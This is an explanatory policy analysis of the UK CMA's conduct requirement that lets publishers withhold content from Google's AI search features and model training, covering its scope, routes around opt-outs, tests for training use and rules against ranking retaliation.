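Turkey moved faster, with an interim order that applies while its investigation continues. Its Competition Board adopted the order on 8 October 2026, and the Turkish Competition Authority announced it on 2 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, Google must let news publishers decide on AI use without any effect on their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google. It must also treat them without discrimination and offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content.

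The Board announced no deadline or technical method, so Google could try to meet the first duty with either a publisher control or a separate crawler. Google will presumably point to its Search Console setting, which does not put a value on the content of sites that stay in AI answers.

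## Defining which uses, products and pages the opt-out covers

After the CMA decided that Google should run the opt-out, it still had to define what publishers could opt out of. The binding definitions and duties are in the nine numbered paragraphs of the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* (CR stands for conduct requirement). The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how it interprets the notice. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that it still complies with the notice, but it must report how far it has followed them. A duty in the notice is therefore firmer than one in the notes, and the CMA moved or dropped several duties between its January draft and its June decision.

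The Financial Times and two news trade bodies had told the CMA that Google did not need six months to prepare for most of the duties. Google said control over single pages would take more engineering, and the CMA gave it nine months for that. The order ends on 10 October 2030 along with Google's designation, unless the CMA varies or revokes the order sooner. If the CMA designates Google again, it may carry the order over.

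### Training, fine-tuning and grounding

The order applies to "Search Content", meaning publishers' content that Google collects through Googlebot or any other crawler that gathers open web pages for search. The definition excludes material that a publisher sends to Google directly. Google notes on the help page for its Search Console setting that excluding a site does not override the owner's choice to take part in services such as Merchant Center, where shops upload product data. If a shop excludes its website, its products could presumably still appear in AI answers.

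Google must let publishers withhold Search Content from training and grounding, both inside and outside search. The January draft covered three of these four uses.

| Use of a publisher's pages | January draft | June order | Google's control | Finest level the order guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding AI answers in search | Covered | Covered | Search Console setting | Single page, from March 2027 |
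| Training and fine-tuning the models that write those answers | Not covered | Covered | Google-Extended | None specified |
| Grounding answers outside search, as in the Gemini app | Covered | Covered | Google-Extended | None specified |
| Training models for services outside search | Covered | Covered | Google-Extended | None specified |

The gap in the draft was deliberate. The CMA reasoned in its *Consultation* (2026) that AI answers in search closely follow the pages that grounding retrieves, so control over grounding would be enough. Google had argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what to display, and so creates no substitute for a publisher's page. It also called the distinction between generative models and ranking models a "false dichotomy" and said that keeping the two apart would probably mean maintaining duplicate models.

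DMG Media and Guardian Media Group replied that this would leave a loophole and that ranking and generative systems were already distinct. The CMA came to agree with them, partly because control over fine-tuning would strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. Google had also softened its position. After warning of duplicate models, it told the CMA that it did not expect to build even an additional control, because it could use Google-Extended.

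Google's assurance on fine-tuning is narrower than the order, however, because it covers only models used solely to write AI search answers. The definition in the CMA's notice covers "the models used to generate responses", without that limit. If Google fine-tunes one model and uses it both to rank pages and to write answers, the order on a plain reading forbids fine-tuning it on withheld pages, but Google has not promised to leave them out. Such a case is plausible, since Google had told the regulator that models can evolve beyond their first purpose.

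The CMA also widened the definition of services outside search. The January draft covered products "offering information retrieval capabilities". The June text drops that phrase, so the final order easily covers a writing assistant that never looks anything up, which would have been hard to fit into the draft.

### Directories and single pages

In January, the duty to offer control by directory and by page appeared only in the notes. The June notice makes both levels of control binding for grounding in search, and also requires that publishers be able to use the controls "effectively and efficiently".

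The CMA had given three examples of pages that a publisher might want to withhold while leaving the rest of its site in: pages that might lose an unusually large share of their clicks to AI summaries, pages whose summaries might damage the publisher's name by being garbled or poorly credited, and premium articles scattered across directories, which no directory setting could isolate. In June the CMA added that finer control would help publishers bargain. Many sites contain some material that they can withdraw without serious loss and some that they can't, and they will stay in if the only choice is the whole site. Finer control lets more of them withhold something, which gives Google more reason to make inclusion worthwhile.

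Google objected that page-level control would force it to re-crawl pages constantly, at a cost to itself and to publishers. The CMA answered that it had seen no evidence of this and that Google already offered comparable tags for other purposes. The strength of the objection depends on how Google builds the control. If publishers add a tag to a page's code, Google learns of a change only when it next crawls the page. However, Google's existing nosnippet tag already works this way, and a new article can carry the opt-out tag from the start. If publishers instead enter page addresses in Search Console, Google does not need to crawl the pages to learn of the change.

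Google also predicted a fragmented and inconsistent experience for users. This is more plausible, since an AI answer might use a newspaper's Monday report but not Tuesday's correction. The CMA still thought the benefits outweighed this problem. Google later conceded that it could build the control in nine months, and warned of damage if the industry settled on a different standard. The CMA has agreed to reconsider the paragraph if such a standard emerges. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on AI preferences. The robots.txt label that Google and three other AI companies backed in October concerns training, so it offers no alternative for grounding.

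The order leaves open how convenient the page-level control must be. Several publishers wanted a fast control that they could automate. Google called such a requirement disproportionate, and the CMA settled for the words "effectively and efficiently" and further talks with the company. If the control were a tag, a newspaper that publishes a hundred articles a day could have its publishing software add it to every article in a chosen category, whereas ticking a box in Search Console for each article would be practical only for the occasional investigation. In January the CMA had also floated a way to block a single page quickly, for instance when an AI answer misreports it, but it left this out of the June order.

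The page-level duty does not cover Google-Extended. The CMA thought that rebuilding that control would cost more and bring less benefit, because leaving the Gemini app hurts a publisher less than leaving search does. Publishers can probably tolerate having to withdraw a whole directory from Gemini.

### What publishers must still accept or refuse together

Publishers asked for separate control over each AI feature in search. They argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode work differently and send readers to websites at different rates. They also feared that, with a single control, publishers who felt unable to leave AI Overviews because it appears at the top of the results would have to let AI Mode use their content too.

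Google told the CMA that search was an integrated product, not "a collection of separable features", and that users increasingly moved between the two features as one experience. The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective, but it thought they might be more onerous and would complicate publishers' decisions, and it had seen no evidence they were necessary. Google's announcement in May that it would combine the two features partly supports this decision, because a switch for AI Mode alone might not have lasted long. But Google chose to merge them, and a rule that follows its product boundaries lets it decide what a publisher must accept as a package.

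Outside search, Google-Extended still combines training and grounding in a single opt-out. Google argued that if publishers could separate the two, they would free-ride by staying in grounding to keep the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA left the opt-out combined for a different reason. It was concerned about Google exploiting its position in search, and it saw no evidence that splitting the control would help with that.

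The free-riding argument is weak, because a publisher that permits grounding already supplies something the product needs. In search, Google also lets a site refuse training through Google-Extended and still receive links from AI Overviews. If Google accepts this in its largest product, it is hard to see why it would be unfair in the Gemini app.

Adding fine-tuning made this bundle larger. A newspaper that wants to keep its text out of the models behind AI Overviews now has to use Google-Extended, which also removes that text from the Gemini app's answers. That is still better than January's proposal, which would have given the newspaper no way to refuse.

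Google had considered finer controls well before the CMA asked for them. The 2024 presentation that Cooper and Arnao described, with its advice to leave grounding out, shows that Google's staff saw grounding as a use that publishers could control separately, and had a commercial reason not to offer that control. It is weaker evidence on whether Google could separate AI Overviews from AI Mode, because AI Mode did not yet exist.

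### New products

Google's controls must "evolve in an appropriate way" as its products do. In its notes, the CMA says Google should define the controls without reference to particular products, so that they cover any service that produces a substantial amount of generative output, draws on Search Content and responds to user queries. In the June version, the CMA also expects Google to extend the controls to new services while it is developing them, since training happens before release. The January version mentioned extending them only at release.

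Some cases are easy. Fortune (2026) reported the regulator's view that the order will apply to the changes to search that Google unveiled in May, which include AI agents. Others are less clear:

- A headline that Google's AI has rewritten uses the publisher's text, but a dozen words are hardly a substantial amount.
- An AI system that only reorders the results page may produce no text at all.
- An agent that watches the web for weeks and then sends its user an alert is responding to a query only in a loose sense.

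Google's practice can differ from the test, as it does with Discover, its feed of suggested articles. People read the feed without typing a query, but Google included AI Overviews in Discover when it announced the Search Console setting. In this case, the setting seems to cover more than the notes strictly require.

The January draft would also have made Google list the products and activities to which each control applied. Google agreed that the definition should not depend on particular products and argued that a list would contradict that. The CMA dropped the requirement so that Google would not have to update the list often for immaterial changes. Google's argument is unconvincing, because the definition can settle what the control covers and the list can give examples. Google keeps such a list for the Search Console setting. On the help page, Google says that the setting affects "certain"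 AI features in search, whereas the order covers all of them, so publishers will want to check which features the list omits.

The loss matters more for Google-Extended, whose scope had already confused publishers. Google must still describe that control, its purpose and its main exceptions, but publishers may have to work out from the description whether the control covers a particular new product.

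### Publishers anywhere, readers in the UK

The draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google's search. Google pointed out that this might reach further than the regulator intended. A French newspaper that British readers could find would count as a publisher, and the order might then govern how Google used its articles in answers to readers in France. The final notice removes the reference to the UK from the definition and limits the duties to AI output shown to people in the UK. Google may generally rely on the location a person's device reports to decide whether they are in the UK.

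The French newspaper is therefore still covered, but only for answers that people in the UK see. The CMA wanted every publisher competing for the same readers to have the same choice. Otherwise, a British site that opted out might lose readers to foreign sites that could not opt out.

This limit has little practical effect now, because Google has offered the Search Console setting worldwide since August. It would matter if Google withdrew the setting outside the UK. The Guardian and The Independent could then keep an article out of AI answers shown in the UK, but not out of those shown in the United States. The Guardian earns 38 per cent of its revenue overseas, by the CMA's figures, and The Independent earns about a quarter in the United States.

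Training is harder to divide by country, since Google may use one model to answer people everywhere. The regulator still expected little difficulty, because Google-Extended already works globally.

### Attribution and performance data

A publisher can make an informed choice about opting out only if it knows how AI answers use its pages. In January the CMA found that Google did not tell publishers how often they appeared in AI Overviews, and that its terms of service barred them from scraping results pages to count for themselves.

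The order requires "clear and detailed metrics". According to the notes, these should include impressions (how often Google displays a publisher's content in an AI feature), clicks and the click-through rate, all separate from the figures for ordinary results. On 3 June Google launched reports that showed impressions (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The click and click-through figures came much later. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*, described them as new on 2 December, the day before the duty took effect.

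Google may combine the figures for all its AI features. Publishers wanted separate figures for each feature, but Google argued that these would be volatile and misleading. Publishers cannot opt out of only AI Mode, so separate figures would not help them set the opt-out, although they might help them decide what to write. To measure the quality of clicks, the CMA requires Google to identify visits that come from AI features, rather than produce a new metric. Each publisher can then check with its own software whether those visitors stay, subscribe or buy anything. Google has since published guidance on recognising search traffic in a site's own analytics. The CMA expects publishers to be able to tell a click in an AI answer from a click on an ordinary link.

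The CMA replaced one vague attribution standard with another. The draft required "sufficient" attribution, and under its notes Google was expected to provide a clear route to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said that this might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA agreed that the test was ambiguous and technically difficult, and removed it. Google must now take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it, while taking account of user experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". In January, those considerations were only in the notes. Many respondents had asked for prominent attribution or a minimum standard, but Google would have to do something fairly blatant to breach the new duty.

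The CMA also dropped factuality metrics, which would have shown publishers how often AI answers were wrong. It reasoned that if only Google had to publish them, nobody could compare its rate with a rival's, and the disclosure might put Google at a disadvantage. Google must instead explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy, and its documentation now includes a page on attribution and factuality.

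Publishers who are misquoted have no special complaints procedure. The regulator thought one would be too onerous given the size of Google's index, and noted that a publisher could withdraw just the affected pages. However, Google does not have to let publishers do this until March 2027.

### A newspaper with three directories

Suppose the newspaper that reported the weedkiller ban keeps its own reporting in a directory called /news/, its recipes in /recipes/ and stories bought from a news agency in /agency/. It wants its reporting to appear in AI answers for now, because the links bring in some readers. It wants to keep its recipes out, because an answer that lists the ingredients and steps leaves readers little reason to click. The news agency has asked its customers to keep its stories out too.

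The newspaper can do most of this today. In Search Console, it can leave the whole domain on "include", register the other two directories as separate properties and set both to "exclude". New recipes then inherit their directory's setting. According to the help page, Google treats addresses with and without "www", and with "http" and "https", as different properties, so an exclusion that covers only one version of the recipe directory will miss pages that the site serves under another.

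| What the newspaper wants | Today | From 3 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes out of AI answers in search, news in | Yes, by directory | Yes |
| One investigation out, the rest of /news/ in | Only with a workaround | Yes |
| Recipes out of future training, but still in AI Overviews | Yes, with Google-Extended | Yes |
| Recipes out of training, but still in the Gemini app's answers | No | Not required |
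| News in AI Overviews, but not in AI Mode | No | Not required |
| Last year's recipes out of models that Google has already trained | No | Not required |
| Agency stories out of AI answers altogether | Only its own copies | Only its own copies |

The workarounds for a single investigation are poor. The newspaper could put the article in a new directory inside /news/ with its own setting, which is feasible before publication but awkward once readers have linked to the article. Or it could add a nosnippet tag and lose the text beneath the headline in ordinary results, which could reduce its traffic. The CMA cites research that Google published in 2019, before it put AI answers in search, in which showing less of publishers' content cut their traffic by 45 per cent.

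Page-level control will not keep news agency stories out of Google's AI answers, because other newspapers buy the same copy and Google can use the version from any newspaper that has not opted out. The agency cannot fix this through Search Console, where only a website's owner can change its settings. It would have to persuade its customers to exclude the stories, or write the exclusion into their contracts.

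## Closing other routes to withheld content

An opt-out under the UK order applies to copies of pages that Google's search crawlers have collected. The same text may be in a public dataset, on a partner's website or inside a model that Google has already trained, and another newspaper may have reported the same facts. Under paragraph 5 of the CMA's notice, Google must therefore not "attempt to circumvent" a publisher's choice by acquiring the withheld content through other sources. This wording addresses what Google tries to do, so it covers some routes much better than others.

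| Route | Does the order close it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Google pays another company to crawl the site | Yes, if Google does so knowingly | Google's contracts and payments |
| Google takes the text from an open dataset | No, if the dataset obtained it legally | The dataset's contents, but not Google's use of them |
| Googlebot finds a copy on another site | Not in the ordinary course of crawling | A search for a distinctive sentence |
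| A model learned the text before the opt-out | No | Tests for training use, which are weak evidence |
| Google uses somebody else's account of the same facts | No | Links in the AI answer |
| Google sells search results to another AI company | No | Very little that a publisher can see |
| An AI agent opens the page for a user | Doubtful | The site's server records |

### Paying someone else to crawl

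Scraping companies copy websites for a fee, often with software that imitates human visitors. The News Media Alliance, an American trade body, told the CMA that many AI developers buy from them. It cited TollBit, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, which had documented nearly 40 such scrapers, many of them advertising ways to evade security systems. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, said deceptive bots feed a trade in content worth "$1bn".

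Google would breach the order if it commissioned a crawl of the local newspaper's withheld recipes. The CMA gives almost the same example in its notes. The January draft said that Google should not pay a third party to crawl a site that had opted out, and the final version in June says that Google should not "knowingly" do so. The change protects Google when a supplier crawls such a site without its knowledge, which seems fair, but it also gives Google a reason not to ask its suppliers where their text came from.

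The newspaper could not detect this by itself. In its server records the scraper would look like an ordinary reader, and even if the newspaper identified the scraper, it would not know who the customer was. The evidence would be in Google's contracts. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* (2026) requires Google to explain the steps it has taken to ensure that it has not circumvented opt-outs through other sources, with the first report due on 3 January 2027. The notice does not specifically require Google to list the companies that supply it with text. Such a list would be more useful than a description of Google's precautions.

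### The dispute over open datasets

An open dataset is a collection that anyone may download. The best known comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. Its crawler visits sites independently of Google, so a newspaper's Search Console settings and Google-Extended label do not affect it. According to the CMA's notes, Google may reasonably acquire withheld content through open datasets, provided that their compilers obtained the content legally.

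Ten respondents to the consultation told the CMA that this would let Google ignore opt-outs. In *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*, DMG Media, the publisher of the Daily Mail, explained that Google made a dataset called C4 by filtering Common Crawl, and that other developers have produced their own versions, such as RefinedWeb and FineWeb. If Common Crawl deleted an article, it would remain in all of these datasets.

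DMG Media also asked which country's law decides whether a dataset's content was obtained legally. Content copied lawfully in a country with permissive copyright rules might qualify, even if the same copying would be unlawful in the UK. DMG Media proposed that the CMA apply UK standards or at least make Google carry out reasonable checks. The News Media Alliance wanted the CMA to bar Google from using any outside dataset, whatever its legal status, for a purpose the publisher had refused. Rethans, another respondent, said that open datasets often lack the source information Google would need to credit the original publisher.

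The CMA kept the exemption. It said that paragraph 5 already dealt with circumvention, that the order concerned content Google collects by crawling, and that open datasets are "by their nature, available to anyone to use".

This makes sense as competition policy. The CMA's power over Google comes from Google's position in search, and start-ups can download the same Common Crawl data that Google can. But the CMA also wanted the order to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and a publisher has less to sell if Google can get the same text free. Guardian Media Group also pointed out that information can be publicly available without being free for every use.

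The exemption is also wider than the CMA's explanation of it. A footnote in the January consultation document, published with the draft, discusses only content withheld through Google-Extended, which does not control grounding in search. But the notes, in both the draft and the final version, cover content withheld through any of the controls, so on a plain reading Google could ground an AI Overview in a dataset copy of a page that the newspaper had excluded. Old copies are of little use for news, but they remain useful for content that doesn't go out of date, such as recipes.

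A filter would be a reasonable compromise. Google knows which sites have opted out, and Common Crawl records the address of each page, so Google could remove those sites' pages before using the data. This would not work for datasets that no longer include the addresses. The CMA did not say what a filter would cost or why Google should not have to apply one. Since the exemption appears only in the notes, the CMA could narrow it without changing the order.

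Publishers have also challenged the datasets directly. In June 2026 the American trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop scraping publishers' content and remove protected material (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). The outcome could affect the UK order. If a court found the copying unlawful, and the CMA accepted that court's law as the relevant one, Google would struggle to argue that Common Crawl had obtained the content legally.

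Others have blocked archives altogether. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that USA Today Co., The Guardian and The New York Times now shut out the Internet Archive, fearing that AI companies would take training data from its copies. Blocking protects future articles but leaves a gap in the historical record.

### Copies on other sites

If a partner site republishes the newspaper's report on the weedkiller ban under licence, the partner is the publisher of that copy and the partner's opt-out setting applies. The newspaper can set terms for that setting in its contract with the partner, as a news agency can with its customers.

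Unauthorised copies are harder to deal with, because a site that steals the report also counts as a publisher under the CMA's definition. Its copy stays available to AI answers unless that site opts out. Paragraph 5 does not obviously help, because Googlebot found the copy through routine crawling and Google did not try to circumvent anything. The newspaper would have to act against the copy under copyright law.

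The News Media Alliance asked the CMA to make Google respect canonical links wherever it gets its content. A canonical link is a line in a page's code that names the original version of the page. If Google applied the original's opt-out to every page that named it, the newspaper's choice would automatically cover licensed copies. Sites that copy articles without permission would leave the line out, but Google already groups duplicate pages when it builds its index and could probably extend an opt-out to near-identical text. The CMA did not adopt the proposal.

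Copies are the easiest route for a publisher to detect. The newspaper can search for an unusual sentence from its own report and see which other sites come up, then check whether AI answers link to them.

### Evasion and lawful substitution

Copyright protects the wording of a report, not the facts in it. If a rival newspaper sends its own reporter to the council meeting, Google may use the rival's story to answer a question about the ban. Google may generally do the same if the rival rewrites the first newspaper's story in its own words. Google has not evaded the opt-out in either case, but the first newspaper may lose its link and get nothing for breaking the story.

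Suppose instead that Google paid the rival to rewrite every story that the newspaper withheld. This would plainly be evasion, even though no withheld sentence would reach Google's AI, because Google would be commissioning the new stories to replace the withheld ones. Paragraph 5 fits this case badly, since Google would be acquiring new text that contains the same information. A broader expectation in the CMA's notes would fit better, namely that Google should not take any action "that would frustrate the effectiveness of the controls".

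Regulators should not try to prevent lawful substitution. If a newspaper could withhold the fact of the ban as well as its own account of it, it could stop residents from learning about a public decision through any AI answer. Cases are harder when a site with no reporters uses automated rewriting to produce a version of each new story within minutes. The News Media Alliance warned that Google could rely on smaller publishers that rewrite or replicate original journalism, which would leave even large publishers with little leverage unless most sites opted out. Whether such a rewrite is lawful depends on how closely it follows the original, and the order does not require Google to check.

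### Text already inside a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters for each article, and every later text adjusts them again. Nobody records how much each article contributed to a parameter's value, and such a record would not help much, because each adjustment depends on the ones before it. The only sure way to remove the weedkiller report is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do every time a publisher opts out.

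Researchers have looked for a cheaper method, called machine unlearning. A common approach is to train the model further on the unwanted text, but in a way that makes it less likely to produce that text. Too little of this training leaves the text recoverable, and too much damages the model's knowledge of related subjects. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), found that much of the supposedly forgotten material came back when they stored the model's parameters less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. The unlearning methods they tested had largely hidden the material instead of removing it.

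News adds a difficulty because the model may have learned about the council's ban from a dozen pages. Removing one newspaper's contribution might not change any answer, and making the model forget the ban would also erase what it had learned from publishers that were willing to be included.

Given these obstacles, the CMA was sensible to limit the training control to future training. But the limit means that a publisher who waits a year to see how the order works will leave that year's articles in any models Google trains in the meantime.

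The effect of old training should fade as Google replaces its models, though the order does not specify how quickly. Developers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one or by training it on an old one's output. Either way, the newspaper's text could still have some influence on the new model without Google accessing the article again. The CMA's notes do not cover this possibility.

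### Tests for training use

A publisher who suspects that Google has trained on withheld text might try a membership inference test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it, so a tester can compare how well the model predicts an article with how well it predicts similar articles that were not in its training data.

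*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was used to train a large language model. Training collections are so big that a single text leaves only a faint trace. Testers would like to calibrate on comparison models trained on similar data, but such data is difficult to assemble. Web text is also repetitive, so a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one in it, while a lightly edited copy may carry the same information without matching the original.

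Another obstacle is that many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which a newspaper cannot see in AI Overviews. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) offers a test that works from the model's output alone. The tester gives the model the start of a passage, asks it to continue, and counts how many short runs of words match the original.

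Jie Zhang and three co-authors argued in 2024 that such tests cannot prove that a model was trained on somebody's data. A proof would need to show how often the test wrongly flags a model that never saw the text. Measuring that would require training the same model without the text, which no publisher can do. Researchers are still trying to evaluate the tests fairly. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) controls for confounders that can make a test look better than it is, such as a difference in age between the texts a model saw and the comparison texts. The makers of the OLMo models publish the training data, so researchers can check whether a test's results are right.

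Zhang and his co-authors thought that planted text could give sound evidence that a model was trained on withheld pages. The newspaper would invent several odd sentences, choose one at random and publish it on those pages. If a later model assigned that sentence a much higher probability than the unused ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They also accepted a model's word-for-word reproduction of long passages as evidence.

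Even a perfect test would show only that the model was trained on the text, not that Google breached the UK order. Google could lawfully have obtained the text from an open dataset, a partner's copy or a crawl before the opt-out. Testing with a planted sentence that first appeared after the opt-out would rule out the earlier crawl but not the other two sources. A publisher's test is therefore most useful as a reason for the CMA to demand Google's training records, which could show where the text came from.

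### Search results for sale, and AI agents

Google also sells access to its search results. A software company can send queries to Google automatically, receive links and snippets, and give them to an AI model that writes an answer. The order covers this when the model is Google's, because the CMA's definition names the Vertex AI service. If another company's model writes the answer, Google supplies the publishers' content but not the generative AI, and the order does not require Google to pass on the publishers' opt-outs.

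DMG Media and the News Media Alliance both asked the CMA to close this gap, and the European Publishers Council asked for safeguards against downstream commercial use more generally. DMG Media pointed out that Microsoft already lets publishers control whether its equivalent service uses their content. The Alliance suggested that Google could at least tell its customers which sites had set limits. The June order contains neither rule. If a newspaper recognised its reporting in another company's chatbot, it could not tell whether Google had supplied it.

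It is unclear whether pages opened by AI agents count as search content. Suppose a user asks Google's agent to find out which nearby councils have banned weedkillers, and the agent opens the newspaper's page to answer. Google did not collect that copy with a crawler gathering pages for search, so under the wording of the notice the newspaper's opt-out may not apply. This is defensible because the agent is doing what the user could have done with a browser. But the user may never see the page, its advertisements or the invitation to subscribe. Paragraph 5 should apply if Google routinely used agent visits to collect withheld pages, but a single visit at a user's request is much harder to call an attempt at circumvention.

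The CMA has said it will monitor the growth of agents because they could change how Google uses publishers' content. Google must also list new AI services in its compliance reports and explain how the controls apply to each. These reports become annual after the first two, so a service that Google launches in late June 2027 need not appear in one until July 2028. The newspaper will probably notice sooner, because its server records show visits from Google's agents under their own name.

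## Preventing penalties in ranking and display

Google could keep a publisher's text out of its AI answers as requested and still penalize the publisher for opting out. It could rank the site's pages lower in ordinary results, cut the text beneath their headlines or drop them from its panels of news links. Companies under other orders have charged a fee for the option they had to provide, or put a warning in front of it. A duty to offer a choice does not rule out any of this, so regulators need a separate rule against penalties.

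Google's record gives publishers some reason to worry. In 2015 the FTC accidentally released part of a staff report from its investigation of Google, which it had closed two years earlier. According to Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, the report showed that Google had demoted certain specialised search sites, or refused to show links to them, in highly commercial categories. The FTC did not act on complaints that Google favoured its own services. However, in a December 2012 letter, Google promised to let website owners keep their content out of its specialised search services, a forerunner of today's AI opt-out.

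### Google Shopping after 2017

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that it gave its own price-comparison service a prominent place on the results page and pushed rival comparison sites down. Google had 90 days to start treating rivals equally. *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, a critical account of Google's compliance by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the Commission let Google choose the method.

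Google chose to auction places in the Shopping box, a valuable row of product photographs and prices near the top of the page. It turned its comparison website into a separate unit, Google Shopping Europe, which had to bid against rival comparison sites. The winning bidder places a shop's product in the box. A user who clicks on the photograph goes to the shop, and only a smaller link leads to the comparison site.

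Rivals could now enter the box, but they had to pay. Suppose a shop pays a comparison site 50 pence for each visitor, and the site's other costs come to 10 pence. If several sites compete for the place, each has to bid close to 40 pence, and nearly all the profit goes to Google. Google Shopping Europe bids under the same rules, but its 40 pence only moves from one part of the group to another.

People disagreed from the start about whether the remedy worked. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the changes "positive" in March 2019, and the official who led the investigation said "we see the remedy working", according to the law firm Shearman. ITPro's *Price comparison rivals blast Google’s “illegal conduct” in ongoing antitrust furore* reported that price-comparison sites called the auction meaningless in an open letter. Google's critics argued that the auction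 did little to increase rivals' traffic, as Truth on the Market's *Case closed* (2021) recounts.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Five years after the fine, the research firm Searchmetrics examined more than a million Shopping ads in the UK and Germany. It found that about 53 per cent of those in the UK still came from Google, MediaPost reported. Nearly half came from other companies, but Searchmetrics thought that most of these were not genuine comparison services. Many were marketing agencies, set up after the fine, that sold ads in the box.

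Hyman and colleagues provide better evidence on clicks. They compared results pages in three European countries with pages in the United States, and found that both the 2017 remedy and a later EU law had changed the layout and labelling. In an online simulation, these changes modestly increased clicks on rivals' links, by an amount that depended on the design of the page and how well known the rival was. Remedies that Google had proposed before 2017 had little effect, and other changes to the page could cancel that small effect. The study did not measure rivals' actual traffic, and it was partly funded by FairSearch, a group formed by companies that had complained about Google.

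The EU's General Court upheld the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in September 2024. Both rulings were about whether Google had broken the law, not whether the auction was an adequate remedy. Scott Morton and van den Boom (2025), in *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?*, concluded that the EU's remedies had failed to restore competition, and warned against giving digital firms too much freedom to design their own remedies. Scott Morton is a paid expert for British advertisers in a case against Google.

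Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, has banned Google from favouring its own services in ranking and in the related crawling and indexing. A year later the European Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search was still breaking the ban. In November 2025, more than eight years after fining Google for favouring its own shopping service, the Commission opened another investigation, into whether Google unfairly demotes news sites that carry material from commercial partners.

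In this case, the Commission demanded equal treatment, and Google applied equal rules in a format that did little for its rivals. Similarly, a publisher that opts out of AI answers could keep an equal chance in the ordinary results while Google draws readers' attention elsewhere on the page.

### Apple's charges for steering

Apple normally takes a commission of up to 30 per cent on digital goods sold in iPhone apps. Developers have long wanted to tell users about cheaper ways to pay, a practice called steering. In 2021 the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment methods.

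Apple complied on terms that made the option nearly worthless. A developer had to build a separate version of its app for the Netherlands and show users a notice that they would not be paying through Apple. Apple also charged 27 per cent on sales that it did not process. On a €10 subscription, Apple would take €2.70 and a card processor perhaps 30 cents, so the developer would pay about €3, as before, and have more work.

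The ACM imposed penalties on Apple of €5 million a week until they reached the maximum of €50 million in spring 2022. Apple's worldwide sales that year came to about $45 million an hour, so the delay cost it little more than an hour's sales in penalties. Apple then dropped the demand for a separate app but kept its 27 per cent commission, and the ACM accepted the revised terms in June 2022. A Rotterdam court upheld the ACM's order in June 2025.

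The Digital Markets Act is stricter on paper, because it requires large platforms to let developers direct users to offers outside the app store free of charge. Apple let developers link out of their apps but barred them from stating their prices inside the app, and it took a commission on purchases made within seven days of following the link. In June 2024 the Commission said in a preliminary view that this broke the law. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and gave it 60 days to comply. Apple introduced new charges that June, which could still total about 20 per cent of a sale, and appealed against the fine.

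Apple's charges were in its published terms, so a developer could work out that the option was a bad deal and complain to the regulator the same day. Google charges publishers nothing for opting out, so any penalty would be a loss of readers, and a publisher would have to work out for itself whether Google had caused it.

### The UK rules against retaliation

Two UK orders now address this risk. Paragraph 9 of the publisher requirement forbids Google to "seek to prevent" publishers from using the opt-out or to penalise them for it, for example by ranking them lower than sites that don't opt out. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026 added a fair ranking requirement, which covers Google's treatment of websites in general.

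| | Publisher requirement, paragraph 9 | Fair ranking requirement, paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 3 December 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| What Google must not do | Seek to prevent or penalise use of the opt-out | Take an opt-out into account when it ranks or presents results |
| Does Google's purpose matter? | Yes, as the CMA reads it | No |
| Results covered | Search outside AI features | Unpaid results, including those inside AI features |
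| Users covered | No stated limit | People in the UK |

Unlike most of the order, paragraph 9 has no territorial limit. The CMA chose this deliberately because it recognised that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries. If The Guardian keeps its articles out of AI answers in Britain, Google must not rank it lower in search results in the United States for doing so.

The weak point of paragraph 9 is the need to prove purpose. In its notes on the requirement, the CMA says that Google should not use ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank" sites that opt out. It applies the same test to changes in display, and expects publishers who opt out to keep features such as snippets. But it accepts that Google may not be able to control every indirect effect of the opt-out on its rankings. One such effect is the risk to ranking that Google raised over fine-tuning, which the CMA thought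 Google could mitigate. Another possible effect is that a site loses visits when it leaves AI answers, and ranking systems that learn from users' clicks then treat it as less popular.

Google breaches the fair ranking requirement if its systems use a publisher's opt-out when ranking UK results, and no one has to prove Google's purpose. The rule would still miss cases where a system ranks a site lower because of an opt-out's indirect effects, without using the opt-out itself. New search features are exempt for up to six months from the duty to treat Google's own services like everyone else's, but not from the rule on opt-outs.

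Google will also have to give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of a ranking change they can act on, and at least 15 of a significant change that Google can explain. If 50 publishers report harm to a market within 30 business days of such a change, Google must pass the details to the CMA. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude complaints that are only about one publisher's position relative to another's, so a newspaper could not use this process if it alone fell in the rankings after opting out.

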